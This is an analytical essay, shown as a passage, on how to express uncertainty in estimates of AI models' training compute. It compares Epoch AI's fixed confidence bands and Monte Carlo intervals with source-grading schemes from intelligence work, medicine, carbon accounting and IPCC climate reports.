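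Since empty fields don't count, adding information can lower a model's confidence label. Suppose a developer has published a model's exact compute but not the size of its dataset. The model is labeled Confident if the analyst leaves the dataset field empty, but Likely or Speculative if the analyst enters a rough guess, even though the compute figure is the same. Readers would have to check the notes to find out which quantity the label describes. At least 2,100 labels must describe something other than compute, since 3,535 of the 3,731 models have a confidence label but only 1,429 have a compute figure.

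The Confident band also covers figures of very different quality. In Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2 and Grok-3 have the same label. Inflection AI stated the compute of Inflection-2 in its announcement. Epoch AI worked out Grok-3's from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. (The list calls this label High-precision and has Low-precision as the next one down. These look like new names for Confident and Likely, but they don't match perfectly, since GPT-4 is Low-precision in the list and Speculative in the documentation.)

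A factor of 3 is far too wide for a total that the developer published. Putting published totals in the same class as inferred figures also causes a calibration problem. If half the figures in a class are exact, they will all fall inside the band, so the class can have 90% coverage only if one in five of the inferred figures falls outside it. The band labeled 90% would then be only an 80% interval for an inferred figure.

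The rule for utilisation is also becoming outdated. It works for pretraining, where an analyst who assumes 0.4 will usually be wrong by a third or less. But developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. The model generates many answers during this phase, which uses the chips inefficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 0.05 to 0.20 for it. If an analyst used 0.4 for a run that was mostly reinforcement learning and the actual utilisation was 0.05, the compute estimate would be 8 times too high, well outside the Confident band.

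Another problem is that the bands are symmetric, so they need a central estimate. Eight of the 33 models on the list have no figure, only a judgement that they are above 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's video generator Sora is on the list because viewers preferred its videos to those of Meta's Movie Gen, which Meta trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had plenty of chips. That suggests a lower limit but gives no central estimate to which a factor of 31 either way could apply. Epoch AI labels Sora Speculative and leaves the compute blank. This is better than inventing a number, but an average of the compute column will omit some of the largest models.

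The training compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5×10^26 FLOP, with a Speculative label that implies a range of 4.8×10^24 to 4.7×10^27. The top of that range is about nine times the largest known training run. The bottom is below Epoch AI's estimate of 1×10^25 to 4×10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic used more compute for Opus 4. Epoch AI's notes on the model are much more useful than the label. In them, Epoch AI says the true figure was probably between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26, which is a range from a factor of 3 below the estimate to a factor of only 1.3 above it.

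The Speculative band for GPT-4 has the same fault. It runs from 6.8×10^23 FLOP, less than Meta used for the much weaker Llama 2 70B, to 6.5×10^26, more than xAI used for Grok 4. Nobody who has looked at the evidence would find either end plausible. The band is that wide because GPT-4 is in the same class as models whose estimates are that uncertain, such as those whose developers mention only "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

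### Calculating an interval

Denain and Wu's study of spending is a good example of the alternative. They wanted to know how much of a company's research and development (R&D) spending on compute goes into the final training runs of the models it releases. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. It came to $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, each over about a year. They didn't disclose the cost of the final runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it for each model:

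cost of run = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak speed came from the specifications of Nvidia's H800, and the other inputs had ranges. The assumed utilisation for pretraining was 0.15 to 0.35, lower than usual because the H800 has slower memory and slower connections between chips than the H100. The assumed price was $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A model's compute also had a range if its developer had disclosed too little to determine it exactly.

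They combined the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. In each of 50,000 rounds, they drew a utilisation, a price and any uncertain compute figures from their ranges and calculated the costs. Sorting the 50,000 results and discarding the lowest 2,500 and the highest 2,500 gives a 90% interval.

For one model with known compute, it's possible to get almost the same answer by hand. Denain and Wu assumed that utilisation and price each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, called a log-normal distribution. The ends of their ranges are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value. Widening them to 90% gives a utilisation of 0.23 to within a factor of 1.72, and a price of $2.12 to within a factor of 1.56. If the two errors are independent, their squares add on the logarithmic scale:

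log(combined factor) = √[(log 1.72)² + (log 1.56)²]

The combined factor is 2.0, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $2.6 million, with a 90% interval of $1.3 million to $5.3 million.

Squaring the errors gives the larger one more weight. Utilisation accounts for about 60% of the combined variance here. If Denain and Wu had known the exact price, the factor would have fallen only from 2.0 to 1.7. A fixed band can't show which input is most worth investigating.

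It is easy to mistake an 80% range for a 90% one. A reader who took $1.50 to $3.00 and 0.15 to 0.35 for 90% intervals would get a combined factor of 1.7 instead of 2.0. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of OpenAI's spending also gave 80% ranges, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Its range for GPT-4o, 1×10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP, becomes about 8×10^24 to 6.3×10^25 as a 90% interval. That is a factor of 2.8 either way, much narrower than a factor of 10, even though GPT-4o is only Low-precision in the list. Calculated intervals can also vary widely between models in the same study. The 80% range for Sora Turbo, the version of Sora that OpenAI released, was 1×10^24 to 1×10^26 FLOP.

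Hailuo 02, a video generator, was the most important uncertain model in the MiniMax calculation. Denain and Wu put its training cost at $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. That median is about 40% of their total for all of MiniMax's final runs in 2025. They considered it reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of the company's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most commercially. This is fairly weak evidence, since a product can earn a lot without being expensive to train.

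The median estimate was that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The conclusion that final runs account for a minority of the spending therefore holds with or without these models, but most of the apparent difference between MiniMax and the other two companies comes from including them.

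### Inputs that are wrong together

In each round, Denain and Wu drew one utilisation and one price and applied them to all the models, because they thought these mostly reflected market conditions at the time. This makes the interval for a total much wider than separate draws for each model would, because shared errors don't cancel. For ten models of equal cost, each known to within a factor of 2, the total would be known to within a factor of about 1.26 if the errors were independent, but only to within a factor of 2 if they were fully shared.

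MiniMax's share without Hailuo shows the effect. Its interval of 6.4% to 23.5% is a factor of 1.9 either way, almost as wide as the factor of 2.0 calculated above for a single model, even though the total covers several models.

Sharing the draws completely probably goes a little too far, because two runs at the same company can have quite different utilisation, but assuming full independence would have been worse. Shared errors also make some comparisons more certain. If chip-hours cost more than Denain and Wu thought, the shares for MiniMax and Z.ai are both too low, and the ratio between them hardly changes. So the compute figures, especially Hailuo's, mainly determine whether MiniMax's share is really higher than Z.ai's.

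Inputs to a single estimate can also depend on each other. Pachot and Petit (2026), in *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts*, estimated the energy used to train and run 41 models. When they had no public figure for a model's training data, they assumed 20 tokens per parameter. Using that rule for training compute turns the usual formula into:

training compute = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

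If the token count is estimated as 20 times the parameter count, and the parameter count is a guess that could be off by a factor of 3, the compute could be off by a factor of 9. An analyst who entered parameters and tokens into a simulation as two independent inputs, each with a 90% interval of a factor of 3, would get a factor of only 4.7. That interval is too narrow because both inputs depend on the same guess.

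The rule can also be wrong in the same direction for many models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 38 tokens per parameter, so the default of 20 would give 2.0×10^25 FLOP, about half the true figure. Pachot and Petit give low, central and high values for the energy of a request to a model, but they attach no probability to the range, so a reader can't tell whether a true value outside it would be surprising.

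Dependence between inputs can also make an interval too wide. Utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows, because the chips spend more time waiting for data from each other. An analyst who draws cluster size and utilisation independently will therefore combine a huge cluster with excellent utilisation more often than is realistic. For compute estimates, this is usually a smaller problem than a hidden shared assumption.

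### What the calculation leaves out

A simulation includes only the uncertainties that the analyst entered. Denain and Wu treated the R&D spending of MiniMax and Z.ai as exact because it came from the companies' own documents. But Z.ai's figure covers only fees for outside computing services and leaves out the cost of the company's own hardware, so the true total may be higher. They also matched each company's spending to models released one quarter later, to allow for the time between training and release. A different delay would change which models enter the calculation.

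The input ranges are still judgements, and small choices can matter a lot. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 0.05 to 0.20 in the main text and 0.01 to 0.10 in the appendix. The geometric means of these ranges are 0.10 and about 0.03, so the same amount of reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much with the appendix's figures. The effect on their results depends on how much of the training was reinforcement learning.

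The shape of a distribution is also an assumption. Cottier and colleagues used a log-normal distribution for the ratio between the compute for developing a model and the compute for its final run, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4. The ratio can't be less than 1, because development includes the final run, but this distribution puts about 1.6% of draws below 1. This hardly affects their results, but it shows that a simulation can produce impossible values without any warning. The choice of method is a bigger problem. Their cloud-price method gave costs about twice as high on average as their hardware method, and an interval calculated within either method would not include that difference.

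GPT-4.5 shows how much this can matter. Epoch AI gives 10th to 90th percentile ranges for its cluster size and training time. If we treat a utilisation of 0.3 to 0.5 the same way and combine the three as independent errors, the hardware estimate of 2.6×10^26 FLOP has a 90% interval of 1.2×10^26 to 5.5×10^26. The listed figure, 6.4×10^25, is well outside that interval. A factor-of-10 band around the listed figure includes the hardware estimate, but a factor-of-3 band would not. The wider band is crude, but it allowed for a factor-of-4 error in the method itself. The calculated interval is probably closer to the truth, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that OpenAI used much of the cluster for something else.

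### Whether the ranges are calibrated

Nobody appears to have published a study of how often the true compute falls inside Epoch AI's bands, or inside calculated intervals like Denain and Wu's. Such a study is difficult mainly because developers seldom disclose a model's compute after outsiders have estimated it.

The cross-validation of benchmark imputation comes closest to a coverage test. Epoch AI lists seven comparisons, four with single models left out and three with the whole Llama 3 family left out. Five of the seven estimates were within a factor of 3 of the true value, and all seven were within a factor of 10. So imputed figures don't seem accurate enough for the Confident band, but a factor of 10 looks adequate for them.

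But with only seven comparisons, an analyst whose bands contained the truth just 65% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all seven right. The comparisons also aren't independent, because Llama 3.1 405B appears twice. Imputation is less reliable for the undisclosed models, which are mostly newer and more capable.

Checks suggest that the Confident band is too wide for well-documented models. Epoch AI estimated the compute of Llama 2 70B in two ways. Meta reported 1.72 million chip-hours on A100s, which gives 7.7×10^23 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 0.40. Counting operations for 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4×10^23 FLOP. The two estimates differ by 9%, and would agree if utilisation had been about 0.43. Cottier and colleagues' two estimates for the cost of OPT-175B were further off, by factors of 1.3 and 2.8, but still within a factor of 3.

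When a developer hasn't disclosed a model's training compute, analysts' estimates can only be compared with each other. Google has not disclosed the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which it announced in December 2023. Epoch AI lists 5.0×10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark imputation and hardware details. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 7×10^25 FLOP in a June 2024 chart, and another outside analyst estimated 8×10^25 FLOP. The highest estimate is 1.6 times the lowest, which looks reassuring.

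These estimates are not really independent, however, because analysts have had to rely mostly on the same few reports about Google's chips. One report gave 77,000 of Google's fourth-generation TPUs, and another implied about 57,000. Each chip has a peak of 275×10^12 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation the two clusters would do 2.2×10^25 and 1.6×10^25 FLOP a month. The chip counts differ by only a third, so the larger uncertainty is training time, which Google hasn't published. Three to six months would give 4.9×10^25 to 1.3×10^26 FLOP, while a single month would give as little as 1.6×10^25. The hardware calculation behind Epoch AI's figure allowed for one to six months and gave about 6×10^25. With a minimum of three months, it would have given about 10^26.

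The analysts may agree because they made similar guesses about how long training took. If Google took a month and a half, all their estimates are too high. Their agreement is a reason to doubt that the figure is off by a factor of 10, but it can't show that any of their ranges would contain the truth nine times in ten.

The fixed bands are probably too wide for published figures and for famous models like GPT-4, which analysts have spent a lot of time on. For obscure models with a Speculative label, there is almost no evidence on whether the bands are too wide or too narrow. Calculated intervals are more likely to be too narrow, because analysts tend to leave out errors they haven't thought of, such as a wrong assumption about what a cluster was for.

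A fairly small study could detect serious miscalibration. If 90% intervals for 20 models are perfectly calibrated, there is only about a 4% chance that 15 or fewer contain the true value. If the intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time, that chance rises to about 76%. Analysts could run this study without waiting for new disclosures by taking 20 models with published compute, hiding the details that frontier developers usually withhold, and asking people who don't know the answers for 90% intervals. The test would still be easier than estimating compute for models whose developers don't disclose it, because developers who publish their compute tend to train smaller models in more conventional ways.

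## Grading the source: schemes from intelligence, medicine and carbon accounting

An error range for GPT-4's compute can allow for the leaked chip count being somewhat wrong. It can't easily allow for somebody having invented the leak, because nobody knows how to put a number on that. Intelligence officers, medical reviewers and carbon accountants have similar trouble with their own evidence, and they use grades to deal with it. Epoch AI's confidence labels also began as grades, before it turned them into ranges. Three figures from earlier sections show how well the schemes from other fields would work for compute:

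- Meta published a training budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B.
- A leak said that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, which comes to roughly 2×10^25 FLOP.
- Epoch AI inferred 3.8×10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4o from its test scores.

Nobody designed these schemes for training compute, so applying them takes some judgement, and another analyst might choose slightly different grades.

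### The Admiralty code

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An officer who receives a report gives it a letter for the source and a number for the information. *Admiralty Scale*, a machine-readable version of the code, lists these grades:

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
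|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability* gives the fuller definitions from a US Army field manual. An A means that there is no doubt about the source's authenticity, trustworthiness or competence, and that it has always been reliable. An F means that the officer knows too little about the source to judge it, which is normal for a new source and isn't a bad grade. The officer should choose the letter and the number separately, so a completely reliable source can still send an improbable report, graded A5.

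Meta's figure would probably get a B2. The figure agrees with the calculation from the model's size and training data, but that agreement doesn't quite justify a 1, because Meta also supplied the size of the training data.

The GPT-4 leak is harder to grade because it isn't obvious who the source is. The analysts Patel and Wong published it, and a reader who knows their work might give them a B. But they got the details from unnamed people, who would get an F because outsiders can't check their record. The code has only one letter for the whole chain. The number would probably be a 3, since the chip count is plausible but unconfirmed.

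The figure for GPT-4o is a calculation by Epoch AI, not a report. Epoch AI is careful and publishes its methods, so B3 seems fair. But B3 would also suit a usually reliable informant inside OpenAI, and nobody at Epoch AI has seen OpenAI's training logs. The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source*, a newsletter article on intelligence from public sources, warns that a reliable source without access to the facts can be sincere and wrong, and that a source with access and a motive to deceive can mislead very precisely. The letter combines honesty and competence in one grade and leaves out access.

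### How consistently people apply it

Researchers have tested the code since the 1960s, and it has performed fairly poorly. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) review the earlier studies and add two experiments. In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace found that people mostly chose matching grades such as A1, B2 and C3. Later work suggested that people used their opinion of the source to judge whether the information was true. If so, the second grade adds little to the first, and the code's 36 combinations work more like a single six-point scale.

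Readers of the code are inconsistent too. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains pairs of reports about camps that the enemy might attack, and asked which attack was more likely given the reports' codes. The captains also gave a probability for each code. In about a third of cases the two answers conflicted. For example, a captain might judge the attack in a report marked A3 more likely than the one in a report marked C1, then give C1 an equal or higher probability.

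Kelly and colleagues tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw only the codes, without any reports, and rated them from 0 to 100. The analysts rated an E1 as more likely to be accurate than an A5, but the A5 as more trustworthy, so the ranking of two codes can depend on how the question is worded. The analysts and the public gave similar answers, which suggests that professional experience doesn't help much with reading the code, though only 62% of the analysts said they knew the grading scales.

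The participants also rated codes twice, to test their consistency. A 2023 study by Mandel and colleagues had found people most consistent when the letter and the number matched. Kelly and colleagues showed that this result depended on the rule for scoring errors. Under their own rule, codes with a moderate mismatch gave the smallest errors in their experiments and in the 2023 data. Researchers therefore don't yet know which codes people read most reliably. None of these studies involved AI, and analysts who know a subject well might do better with a real report in front of them.

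### GRADE

Medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain they are about the effect of a treatment. The four ratings are high, moderate, low and very low. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, describe part of a simplified version. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high. Evidence from other studies starts at low, because patients who got the treatment may have differed from the rest in ways that researchers can't fully correct for. Reviewers then lower the rating if they find problems of five kinds, most of which have a rough counterpart for compute:

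| Reason for rating down | In medicine | For a compute figure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients or doctors knew who got the drug | The source gains from a high or low figure |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree | Two methods disagree, as they do for GPT-4.5 |
| Indirectness | The patients studied differ from those of interest | The analyst infers the figure from other models |
| Imprecision | The error range is too wide to settle the question | The same |
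| Publication bias | Researchers or companies left some studies unpublished | Developers publish only some of their figures |

Reviewers can also raise the rating. The evidence can go up a level if a treatment made some outcome more than twice as likely, or less than half as likely, because other differences between the groups seldom explain an effect that large. It can also go up if larger doses have larger effects. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* also allows a higher rating when the likely biases would have made the observed effect look smaller.

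GRADE's starting levels don't suit estimates about AI. A randomised trial starts at "high" because it is good at showing that a treatment caused a difference between two groups. OpenAI trained GPT-4 once, with no comparison group, and the analyst is only estimating a quantity. A new hierarchy in which developers' figures start at "high" and leaks start at "low" would make the grade depend on a ranking of methods that is often wrong. For GPT-4.5, for example, rough hardware evidence probably gave a better figure than test scores did.

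GRADE's guidance for modelled evidence fits better. *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, a review for a European Commission initiative, started each modelled result at the lowest certainty among the model's main inputs. This rule suits the GPT-4 leak, where the chip count is the weakest input, so the compute figure starts at low or very low certainty. It suits GPT-4o badly because the weak part of that estimate is the assumption that GPT-4o needed as much compute as a typical model with the same test scores. The main inputs are the test scores and the published compute of other models, which are both fairly good, so the estimate starts at a higher certainty than the GPT-4 figure.

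Reviewers would have to lower the rating for that separately. *Certainty of the Global Burden of Disease 2019 Modelled Prevalence Estimates* did something similar for estimates of how many people have back pain, neck pain and knee arthritis. It assessed both the quality of each disease model's inputs and how sensibly the model was built, although no GRADE guidance existed for modelled prevalence. For GPT-4o the main problem would be indirectness. This is unfortunate because, according to *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, indirectness needs the most judgement, and agreement between GRADE reviewers on the overall rating is only fair to substantial.

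GRADE reviewers rate their certainty in a claim, such as that a treatment has an important effect, rather than in a number. This approach would be useful for compute with almost no changes. In one meta-analysis (a study that pools several trials), steroids for pneumonia prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% range of 6 to 52. If doctors consider preventing 5 deaths per 1,000 important, the whole range is above that threshold and the rating stays the same. If they set the threshold at 10, the range crosses it and the rating drops a level.

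The same reasoning works for GPT-4o. The errors in Epoch AI's own tests of benchmark imputation imply a range of about 7.6×10^24 to 1.9×10^26 FLOP for its training compute. An analyst would lower the rating for the claim that OpenAI used more than 10^25 FLOP, but not for the claim that it used more than 5×10^24. Whether the evidence is good enough depends on the question, and a grade attached to the source can't reflect that.

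### Scores in carbon accounting

Banks often have to estimate the emissions of companies that publish little, and carbon accountants have built scales to grade these estimates. PCAF, the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials, sets a standard for calculating the emissions that banks and investors finance. PCAF (2025) scores each estimate for shares and corporate bonds from 1 (best) to 5. The right-hand column below is an attempt at the nearest equivalent for compute.

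| Score | Evidence about a company's emissions | Nearest equivalent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's figure, checked by an auditor | A published total, checked by an auditor |
| 2 | The company's unchecked figure, or a calculation from its energy use | A published total, or a calculation from the developer's chip-hours |
| 3 | A calculation from how much it produces | A calculation from parameters and tokens |
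| 4 | Its revenue times the average emissions per dollar in its sector | Test scores and the typical compute behind them |
| 5 | Sector averages and the size of the investment | The developer's size or total spending |

Meta's figure gets a 2 because Meta published no audit of it. AI developers effectively can't get the best score until somebody audits training runs.

The compute estimate for GPT-4o gets a 4, and it is quite similar to an emissions estimate based on revenue. If a bank multiplies a steelmaker's revenue by the steel industry's average emissions per unit of revenue, it will overestimate the emissions of a company with unusually clean furnaces. Benchmark imputation likewise overestimates the training compute of efficiently trained models.

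PCAF has no sensible score for the leak. The numbers of chips and days are physical data, like energy use, which would suggest a 2, but PCAF expects physical data to come from the company itself. Its scale rates how directly the data measure emissions, on the assumption that the data are genuine. Banks can usually assume this because they use company reports and established data providers.

Banks must also report an average score for their portfolios. If half of a portfolio scores 1 and half scores 5, the average is 3, the same as if every estimate scored 3. This problem would be severe in a database of compute estimates, because open models would get most of the good scores and frontier models most of the bad ones.

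Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, applied a similar idea to AI models directly. They estimated the emissions from training 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and sorted the models into three tiers. Unlike PCAF's table of scores, each tier comes with its own error range:

| Tier | What the developer disclosed | Error in estimated emissions |
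|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware type, chip-hours or total FLOP | ±5–15% |
| 2 | FLOP, without hardware or training time | ±40–70% |
| 3 | Parameter count only, or nothing useful | ±90–150% |

Tiers 1 and 2 overlap. A developer that publishes only a FLOP total meets the description of both, because Tier 1 lists FLOP as one of the alternatives. The assigned error could therefore be 5% or 70%, depending on how one reads the definitions. Meta also disclosed its hardware, so Llama 3.1 405B belongs in Tier 1 under either reading.

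Wang and colleagues covered only open models, so their study left out GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Their tiers depend on which fields have an entry, so an analyst who accepted the leak about GPT-4 would put it in Tier 1 with Llama. GPT-4o belongs in Tier 3 because OpenAI disclosed nothing about its training. But if the analyst first copied Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8×10^25 FLOP into the compute field, GPT-4o would look like a Tier 2 model, and a guess based on test scores would be treated as a known input. The only protection is to record where each entry came from, as Wang and colleagues do.

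Putting the results together shows how little the schemes agree on the leak:

| Scheme | Meta's published total | Leaked chip count for GPT-4 | Imputed compute for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiralty code | B2 | B3 or F3 | B3 |
| GRADE, for more than 10^25 FLOP | High | Low or very low | Low |
| PCAF | 2 | 2 or no score | 4 |
| Hugging Carbon | Tier 1 | Tier 1 or outside the scheme | Tier 3, or Tier 2 by mistake |

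### When the best source has a motive

The developer's employees know a training run's compute best, but the developer may want the figure to look high or low. Medicine has long had this problem with drug companies. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the agency considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

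Grading each paper separately might not have revealed this, because many of the published trials could have been sound. Under Core GRADE, reviewers should consider a lower rating when all the trials are small and companies paid for most of them. That rule helps in medicine because some trials have independent funding. For frontier models, every first-hand compute figure comes from the company that trained the model, so the rule would lower every figure's rating equally and wouldn't help an analyst tell which figures are more reliable.

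GRADE's advice on the direction of bias is more useful. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of trials in which doctors knew which malaria patients were taking an extra drug, primaquine. Doctors who know this tend to blame the drug for any symptoms, so the trials would be expected to exaggerate its side effects. The trials still showed no increase in side effects. The direction of the bias made that result more convincing, so the reviewers were right not to lower the rating.

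OpenAI told investors in a memo that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic had 1.4. Any bias would have raised OpenAI's figure and lowered Anthropic's, so the true gap was probably no more than 0.5 gigawatts. Readers can infer this limit by considering OpenAI's motive. Under the Admiralty code, a source with a stake in the figures gets a worse letter, but from that readers can only conclude that they should trust both figures less.

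This works only when the motive is clear. A developer might understate its compute to seem efficient or overstate it to impress investors, and some developers have reason to do both.

Developers also publish wrong figures without a motive to mislead. Wang and colleagues found 338 models with published emissions and dropped 46, or 14%. Of these, 33 had clear faults such as typing mistakes or wrong units, and the other 13 were implausible. The page for one text-moderation model listed training emissions of 0.04 grams of CO₂, about the amount caused by running a single chip for one second. Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B had a figure of 5,380 tonnes, nearly ten times the estimate for GPT-3, although its stated compute was about a hundred times smaller. Nvidia's figure has since disappeared from the model's page. A scheme that rates developers' own figures highest would have given most of the dropped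 figures a top grade, although simple arithmetic was enough to catch them.

### When several reports are really one

The Admiralty code's best grade for information requires confirmation from other sources. The US Army's full definition specifies that these sources must be independent, but the short list of labels uses only the phrase "other sources", so a hurried analyst could easily count copies of the same report as confirmation.

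An analyst who found the leaked GPT-4 chip count in four places would still have had only one source for it, Patel and Wong's article.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a leaked chip count is right. A second outlet then reports the same number. If the outlet has its own source, suppose it would report that number 80% of the time if it were right and 5% of the time if it were wrong. The probability that the number is right rises to:

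(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 96%

If the outlet copied the leak, it would print the same number whether or not the number was right, so the probability stays at 60%, no matter how many outlets copy it. If the analyst thinks the outlet is equally likely to have copied the leak or had its own source, the probability rises to 72%. Most of the value of a second report depends on whether it had its own source, which outsiders often can't find out because journalists protect their sources.

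George Hotz's earlier account of GPT-4 had half as many experts as Patel and Wong's, but about the same total number of parameters. The difference suggests that Patel and Wong didn't simply copy Hotz, though both accounts could go back to the same person at OpenAI. The agreement supports only the parameter count. Hotz's description of the experts is no evidence about the 25,000 chips, so rating the whole leak 1 or 2 would overrate the chip count, which is the number that matters most for compute.

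GRADE and PCAF don't solve the problem of copied reports either. Copies of one leak always agree, so they would pass GRADE's check for inconsistency. Wang and colleagues could remove 1,411 duplicates from their list of models because copied models are fairly easy to recognise, but a rewritten news story is harder to recognise as a copy.

### What a tier says about error

A grade alone doesn't give the size or direction of the likely error. PCAF's table ranks a figure based on revenue below one based on production, but a reader can't tell from the scores whether to expect an error of 20% or a factor of 5. Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by giving each tier a range, but their own tests show that this is hard to do.

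In one test, they hid some of the information about Tier 1 models, re-estimated the models' emissions with the methods for the lower tiers, and compared the results with the original values. With compute known but training time hidden, half of the estimates were off by more than 57% and a tenth by more than 120%. With compute hidden as well, half were off by more than 99% and a tenth by more than 192%. The test was a little too easy because it kept the type of chip, which developers of real Tier 2 models often don't disclose.

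Wang and colleagues conclude that even Tier 3 estimates are accurate to within an order of magnitude, but percentage errors can't show this, because an estimate that is 100 times too low is only 99% off. Guessing zero for every model would give an error of 100% each time, only slightly worse than the typical Tier 3 error. Measuring the errors as factors would have revealed any large underestimates.

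In another test, they compared their method's estimates with the emissions that developers had published for 292 models. After they removed the most extreme errors, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of 2 and 82% were within a factor of 3. The other 18% were off by more than a factor of 3, even though these models were better documented than most.

The direction of the error is sometimes predictable, but the tier doesn't show it. When Wang and colleagues couldn't tell which GPU a developer had used, they assumed Nvidia's A100. They estimate that training on the newer H100 family produces about 56% lower emissions for the same compute, so assuming an A100 makes the emissions estimate for a model trained on H100s about 2.3 times too high. More and more models are trained on H100s, so estimates in the lower tiers probably tend to be too high, and averaging over thousands of models won't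 remove that bias.

### The case for grades

Still, one advantage of grades over error ranges is that they take less work to produce. Wang and colleagues sorted thousands of models by using software to extract details such as chip type and training time from the documents, with five people checking a sample. Calculating a careful interval for each model would have taken far longer, and for about half of the entries the developers had disclosed so little that the result would have been mostly guesswork. Those poorly documented models caused only about 7% of the estimated emissions, so more precision there would hardly have changed the total.

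PCAF makes a similar argument for accepting poor data. Rough estimates with bad scores can still help a bank find its largest emissions, which it couldn't do while waiting for audited figures from every company. The bank can also use the scores to decide which companies to ask for better data.

Other people can also check a grade. They can open a technical report and see whether it gives chip-hours, but they can't look up whether an analyst was right to assume 30% to 50% utilisation. When a grade involves judgement, the grader can still publish the rule behind it. Guyatt and colleagues mention three reviews that treated a study as high-risk if it had at least one, two or three serious flaws, respectively. These rules are somewhat arbitrary, but each review stated its own, so a reader who disagrees can apply a different one.

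The most important argument is that analysts sometimes cannot honestly give a probability. Guyatt and colleagues admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, and doubt that anybody ever will. With the Admiralty code's F and 6, an analyst can say that a source's reliability or a report's accuracy cannot be judged. An error range has no equivalent, because even a very wide one has a stated probability of containing the true value.

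The objection is that readers need a probability to act on the figure and will supply their own if the analyst doesn't. Samet's captains weren't even consistent with themselves when they did this. This is a good reason to give a number whenever there is some basis for it. For example, an analyst who had followed one publication's leaks for years and knew that eight in ten proved right could replace the letter with a percentage. Hardly any such record exists for leaks about frontier training runs.

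## Stating a grade and a range together

Analysts can give both a grade and a range, as long as readers can tell which is which. Climate scientists and US intelligence analysts keep the two on separate scales, and a notation called NUSAP has a place for each. Life-cycle assessors, who add up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to waste, calculate the range from the grades. Doing the same for training compute would save work, since grades are easier to produce than ranges, but it only makes sense if the grades predict the size of the error.

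### Confidence and likelihood in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out its rules for describing uncertainty. Report authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. On a separate likelihood scale, each term stands for a range of probabilities. For example, "very likely" means at least 90%.

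Confidence is different from probability, so somebody can be highly confident that a coin is fair and still give heads a 50% chance. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings without a confidence level, much as an officer using the Admiralty code can give an F or a 6 when a source's reliability or a report's accuracy can't be judged. They also shouldn't write "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows, because that phrase means a probability of 33% to 66%.

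The appropriate precision for a statement depends on what its authors know. Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish six situations, and the AI examples on the right roughly match them.

| What authors know | What they should state | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous or nobody can measure it | Evidence and agreement only | A developer's total, when nobody agrees what it includes |
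| The direction but not the size | Confidence, if possible | OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible | GPT-4o's compute, from test scores |
| A range | Its probability if possible, otherwise confidence | Claude Opus 4, 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 FLOP |
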